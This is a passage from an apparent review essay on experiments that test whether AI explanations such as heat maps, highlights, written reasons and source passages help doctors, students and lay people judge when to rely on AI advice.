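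Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest with the AI's answer alone (25.8 points) and smallest with written explanations (17.7 points), though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice hardly changed the doctors' accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors' expertise protected them from it.

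There is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. Even if the doctors had accepted every piece of wrong advice, their accuracy on those cases could have fallen only from about 11.5% to zero. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could fall much more. Accuracy also doesn't change when a doctor follows the AI by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another.

The researchers tried to allow for the difficulty of the task by giving it to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the doctors did. They also counted participants as "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found a higher proportion of them among the students. But only two or three of each person's 12 cases had wrong advice. A doctor who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of those cases would get them all wrong about three times in four, and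 would be counted as deferential. The measure therefore includes people who didn't defer to the AI but didn't know the answer, which also helps to explain why deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

The written explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the improvement held even when the AI was wrong. For lay people given wrong advice, the explanations made confidence a worse guide. This difference is better evidence that expertise matters, because it doesn't depend on how many answers the doctors got right without AI.

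Among doctors who received written explanations, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis first. The reason to do so is to reduce the risk of over-reliance, since the order had no measurable effect on final accuracy.

### Why the trials disagree

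The AI's advice was right about 80% of the time in both tasks, so accuracy doesn't explain why annotations helped on head CT scans while Grad-CAM did little for skin photographs. A likelier reason is that knowing where to look helps more with CT scans. A small bleed is easy to overlook, and once a doctor has found it, the diagnosis is mostly done. In a close-up of a mole, the doctor can already see the mole, so a heat map that marks it doesn't help them decide whether it is cancer, just as marking a fetus's head doesn't show its age.

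The effect of highlights also depends on how readers already treat the AI's advice. Doctors who tend to reject good advice will benefit from almost anything that makes them accept more of it, as long as the AI is usually right. Persuasion helps less, and can do more harm, when lay people already tend to follow the AI. The choice of comparison can also make similar results look different. A trial that compares annotated advice with no advice will show a large benefit, but most of it may come from the AI's answer. The neurosurgeons' accuracy rose by 6.0 points compared with having no advice, but only 0.8 of those points came after the heat maps appeared.

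These comparisons are between doctors who saw a highlight and doctors who didn't, or between one kind of highlight and another, so none of them isolates the effect of faithfulness. A more informative trial would give every doctor the same AI answers, but show half the doctors the real heat maps and the other half equally convincing maps from a network with scrambled weights. If both groups did equally well, any benefit of the maps would come from something other than what they reveal about the model.

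## Whether highlights help people catch wrong answers

If an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to follow it will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier experiment on fake hotel reviews. People working alone were 51.1% accurate, and people who saw an AI's answers and explanations were 74.6% accurate. But the AI alone was 87.0% accurate, so the people who saw its answers would have done better by accepting all of them.

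Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so a person working with the AI could do better than either alone only if each corrected some of the other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. For the reviews, participants earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

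Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, LIME highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer. For logic questions, the explanation was a short written argument adapted from a test-preparation book.

On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone and 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, which was also better than the AI alone. With highlights added, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, and phrases chosen by a person worked no better than those chosen by LIME.

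The averages combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the AI's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less.

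The confidence score was also hard to improve on. In each set of 50 reviews, seven of the AI's eight mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. When the researchers highlighted evidence for both answers in these uncertain cases, people agreed with the AI less often, but their final accuracy didn't improve. The AI was right on 18 of the 25, so people who disagreed with it more often but indiscriminately would have lost more correct answers than they gained.

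### Adding an explanation to the answer

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an explanation from that of the answer by showing them one after the other. Twenty-seven students solved puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing either a heat map or a written explanation. The heat maps came from covering small squares of the picture and measuring how much the model's score changed.

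| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. With only 27 students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Nobody got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so part of the rise in confidence may have come from the extra time.

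In a second experiment, 100 students worked in five groups of 20. Those without AI were 24.6% accurate, and the four groups with AI were between 53.5% and 60.5% accurate. One of these four groups saw only the AI's answer. The other three also saw either a heat map, a written explanation, or the probability the AI gave each of the eight options. None of the differences among the four groups with AI was statistically significant.

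When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who read explanations. The differences among the groups on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). They are also hard to interpret because the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each group and the AI's answers came from different models.

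Students who saw the probabilities could have made better use of them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if a simple rule had replaced the student's answer with the AI's whenever the AI's top probability led its second by more than 10 percentage points.

The results were very different for logic questions. Another 80 students each answered ten LSAT questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six of them. The last column shows how often students rejected a wrong answer and chose the right one.

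| Shown with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Accepted correct answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations led to significantly higher accuracy than any other display, and students who read them did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written reasons suit a verbal task better than a visual one. The wording may also have mattered, because the expert texts, taken from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, argued for each answer, even the wrong ones. ChatGPT-5 was instructed to describe how each answer related to the question. Even the most successful group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The experiment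 didn't include heat maps.

### Do more faithful highlights help more?

Highlights may fail to help people because they are unfaithful. One way to test this is to compare real heat maps with maps that contain no information about the model. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) came close to this comparison. They asked 320 people to decide whether a classifier had labeled photographs correctly. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes the researchers had caused by slightly altering the photograph.

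Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Two groups also saw heat maps explaining the classifier's answer, made with either Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier's score high. A third group saw maps from a separate network that marks the most prominent object in an image and has no access to the classifier. A fourth saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

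| Display | Many kinds of object | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map from the separate network | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

People did about as well with maps unrelated to the classifier as with Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, they did significantly worse with extremal perturbation than with the unrelated maps. The comparison is imperfect because the unrelated maps mark the main object and Grad-CAM often does too, so the two can look alike.

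Heat maps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match how often each kind of photograph occurs in the full collection. For photographs of many kinds of object, the classifier alone was 80.8% accurate, people who saw its confidence score were 84.8% accurate, and people who saw heat maps were up to 88.8% accurate. Most explanations made people accept more of the classifier's labels, which works well when most labels are right.

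The researchers also checked whether people did better on pictures whose heat maps got higher automatic scores. The correlations were weak, from −0.12 to 0.22. However, these scores measured how well the maps matched boxes that people had drawn around the object, so they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) used the deletion score, which is meant to measure faithfulness. Its 1,150 participants studied a model's answers to some photographs, with or without heat maps, and then predicted its answers to new photographs without maps. One model used the background to tell huskies from wolves. By the end, people trained without maps predicted its answers correctly 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those trained with Grad-CAM maps. For a model that often confused two species of fox, none of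 the six heat-map methods helped.

Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people and, if anything, slightly less useful. This is only weak evidence that faithfulness doesn't make maps more useful, because the study compared just six methods and the deletion score itself is unreliable, as the ROAR experiment and later tests showed. Colin and colleagues attribute the failure on foxes to the same problem that hid the blurred backgrounds: a map can mark an ear without showing whether its width or its pointed tip matters. They found that maps were less useful when the marked areas of the two classes looked more alike.

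### Moving the highlight by a known amount

Methods also differ in how their maps look, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing an AI whose rule they knew. They showed 200 people wavy curves. The AI labeled a curve A if one short stretch contained an added peak, and B if that stretch contained an added valley. Other parts of the curve had similar bumps, so people needed the highlight to find the right stretch. The researchers shifted the highlight by different amounts and asked people to predict the AI's label. People who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

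| Overlap between highlight and true stretch | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did significantly worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with a perfect highlight, and nobody in these two groups predicted more than 75% of the labels correctly. The result for 85% overlap was inconclusive. So faithfulness matters to people, at least when they have no other way to work out what a model is doing. But even with perfect highlights, most people couldn't name a simple rule. People's ratings of the explanations were related to how well they predicted the AI only when the highlights were perfect.

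Predicting an AI's answer is different from judging whether the answer is right, but it might help. Someone who knows that a model relies on snow to recognize wolves can expect it to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022), explanations helped people predict an AI's answers when it was wrong, but slightly hurt their predictions when it was right. This fits the idea that, without an explanation, people expect the AI to answer as they would.

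Baer and colleagues describe three experiments in which people made decisions with an AI that gave either correct or deliberately wrong explanations. The wrong explanations made people less accurate, for example at identifying birds. But an explanation can be wrong about the bird and still be faithful to the model. If a classifier misidentifies a bird because it mistakes a shadow for a dark wing, a faithful explanation will cite a dark wing that the bird doesn't have. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied faithfulness but measured trust. They found that the classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did, and that nonsensical explanations could reduce trust.

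None of these experiments varied only the faithfulness of the highlights while measuring how often people accepted correct advice and overrode wrong advice, so it is still unknown whether more faithful highlights help people judge when to rely on the advice.

### Can the user check the answer?

Faithfulness may matter less than whether an explanation lets people check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they make this checking possible. If an AI says that a bridge opened in 1932 and highlights a sentence in a reliable history that gives the date, a reader can confirm the answer in seconds. If it calls a hotel review fake and highlights the word "Chicago", the reader learns what influenced the AI but still can't tell whether the review is fake. Fok and Weld think most tasks are more like the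 second example, whatever the method of explanation.

They also distinguish between grading reliance by its outcome, as with the two rates in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, and grading it by the person's strategy. If an AI is usually right and a person has no way to check it, following its advice is a sensible strategy even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people may not check an AI's answer even when they can, because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard enough that checking without one took a lot of effort. Explanations that were harder to understand led to more over-reliance, and paying people more for correct answers led to less.

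The two accounts fit together. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, checking exposes a mistake with probability q, catching a mistake is worth B, and checking costs C. Checking is then worthwhile if

p × q × B > C

For example, suppose the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking always works, and each mistake caught saves an hour of later work. Checking is then worth 12 minutes per answer, so it isn't worthwhile if people have to read a report for 20 minutes, but it is if a highlight lets them find the right paragraph in one. Vasconcelos et al. study the benefit of catching a mistake (B) and the time checking takes (C), while Fok and Weld study the chance that checking catches a mistake (q). If a highlight gives people no way to recognize a mistake, q is zero and the highlight is useless for checking, however much time it saves.

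This may explain why highlights helped so little with the reviews. People needed about 17 seconds per review and could judge most of them correctly by reading, so highlights could save them little effort. Highlights could even make checking less thorough. Bansal and colleagues describe a review with a highlighted positive opening and a negative ending. A reader who stopped early would miss the ending.

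Highlights can also slow people down. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, with advice from GPT-4. Highlights raised the average time per case from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds for trained tutors and from 6.9 to 12.6 seconds for other people, without significantly changing accuracy. GPT-4 chose the phrases to highlight, so they were not computed from its internal workings and may not have shown what its advice was based on.

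Written reasons took about as long to use as highlights and significantly increased over-reliance, while highlights did not. When GPT-4's advice was wrong, people also answered wrongly 65% to 84% of the time, depending on the condition. Chen and colleagues count all of these errors as over-reliance, but people working without AI also got more than half of such cases wrong.

### Persuasion without checking

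An explanation that can't be checked may still persuade people. Users interviewed for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) said they judged ChatGPT's answers partly by its explanations. One said a fuller explanation would make them more able to rely on the answer. Judging answers this way wouldn't work if the AI wrote equally good explanations for right and wrong answers.

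Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested 320 people on questions such as whether a student had passed a course, given facts about the student's family, health and study habits. GPT-4o supplied an answer and, for most participants, an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles significantly changed accuracy compared with the answer alone, but the explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Fok and Weld would predict the lack of improvement in accuracy, because nobody could confirm from the available facts whether the student had passed.

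*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested another possible aid, showing how the AI judged each kind of evidence separately. Its 240 participants decided whether used-car prices were reasonable. Some saw only the AI's overall answer. Others also saw one answer based on the photographs and another based on the car's specifications, and some of them also read an explanation of each answer. Overall appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the overall answer alone and 66.9% with the separate answers and explanations.

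| | Overall answer only | Separate answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Difference | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Overall appropriate reliance | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People followed the AI's advice more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the gap between the two rates hardly changed. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, following it more often raised their overall accuracy.

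The separate answers increased reliance only when they agreed. People seem to have taken agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the two answers agreed. The display might work better in a system where disagreement does signal a likely mistake. The paper cites an earlier experiment of this kind, in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers.

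### Source passages

Checking is most practical when the answer comes from a document. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer, and a third had a language model's explanation of why the answer was appropriate.

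Both shorter formats saved time. People with the three paragraphs judged the facts about as accurately as people with the full article, but people with explanations accepted more of the AI's answers and caught fewer of its mistakes. Reduced effort can't explain this difference, since both formats reduced it. The paragraphs let people check the AI's answer against the source, while the explanation mostly gave them another argument for accepting the answer. Irons and colleagues also cite an earlier fact-checking experiment in which people were more likely to accept false claims when a language model's explanation supported them.

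A search formula chose the useful paragraphs because they shared words with the answer. It didn't measure what had influenced the AI, which ContextCite tries to do, so the paragraphs were not faithful highlights. A passage that the AI never used can be just as good for checking a fact against a document as one that it did. Word matching has limits, though, and Irons and colleagues suggest that people may need the full article for more complicated answers.
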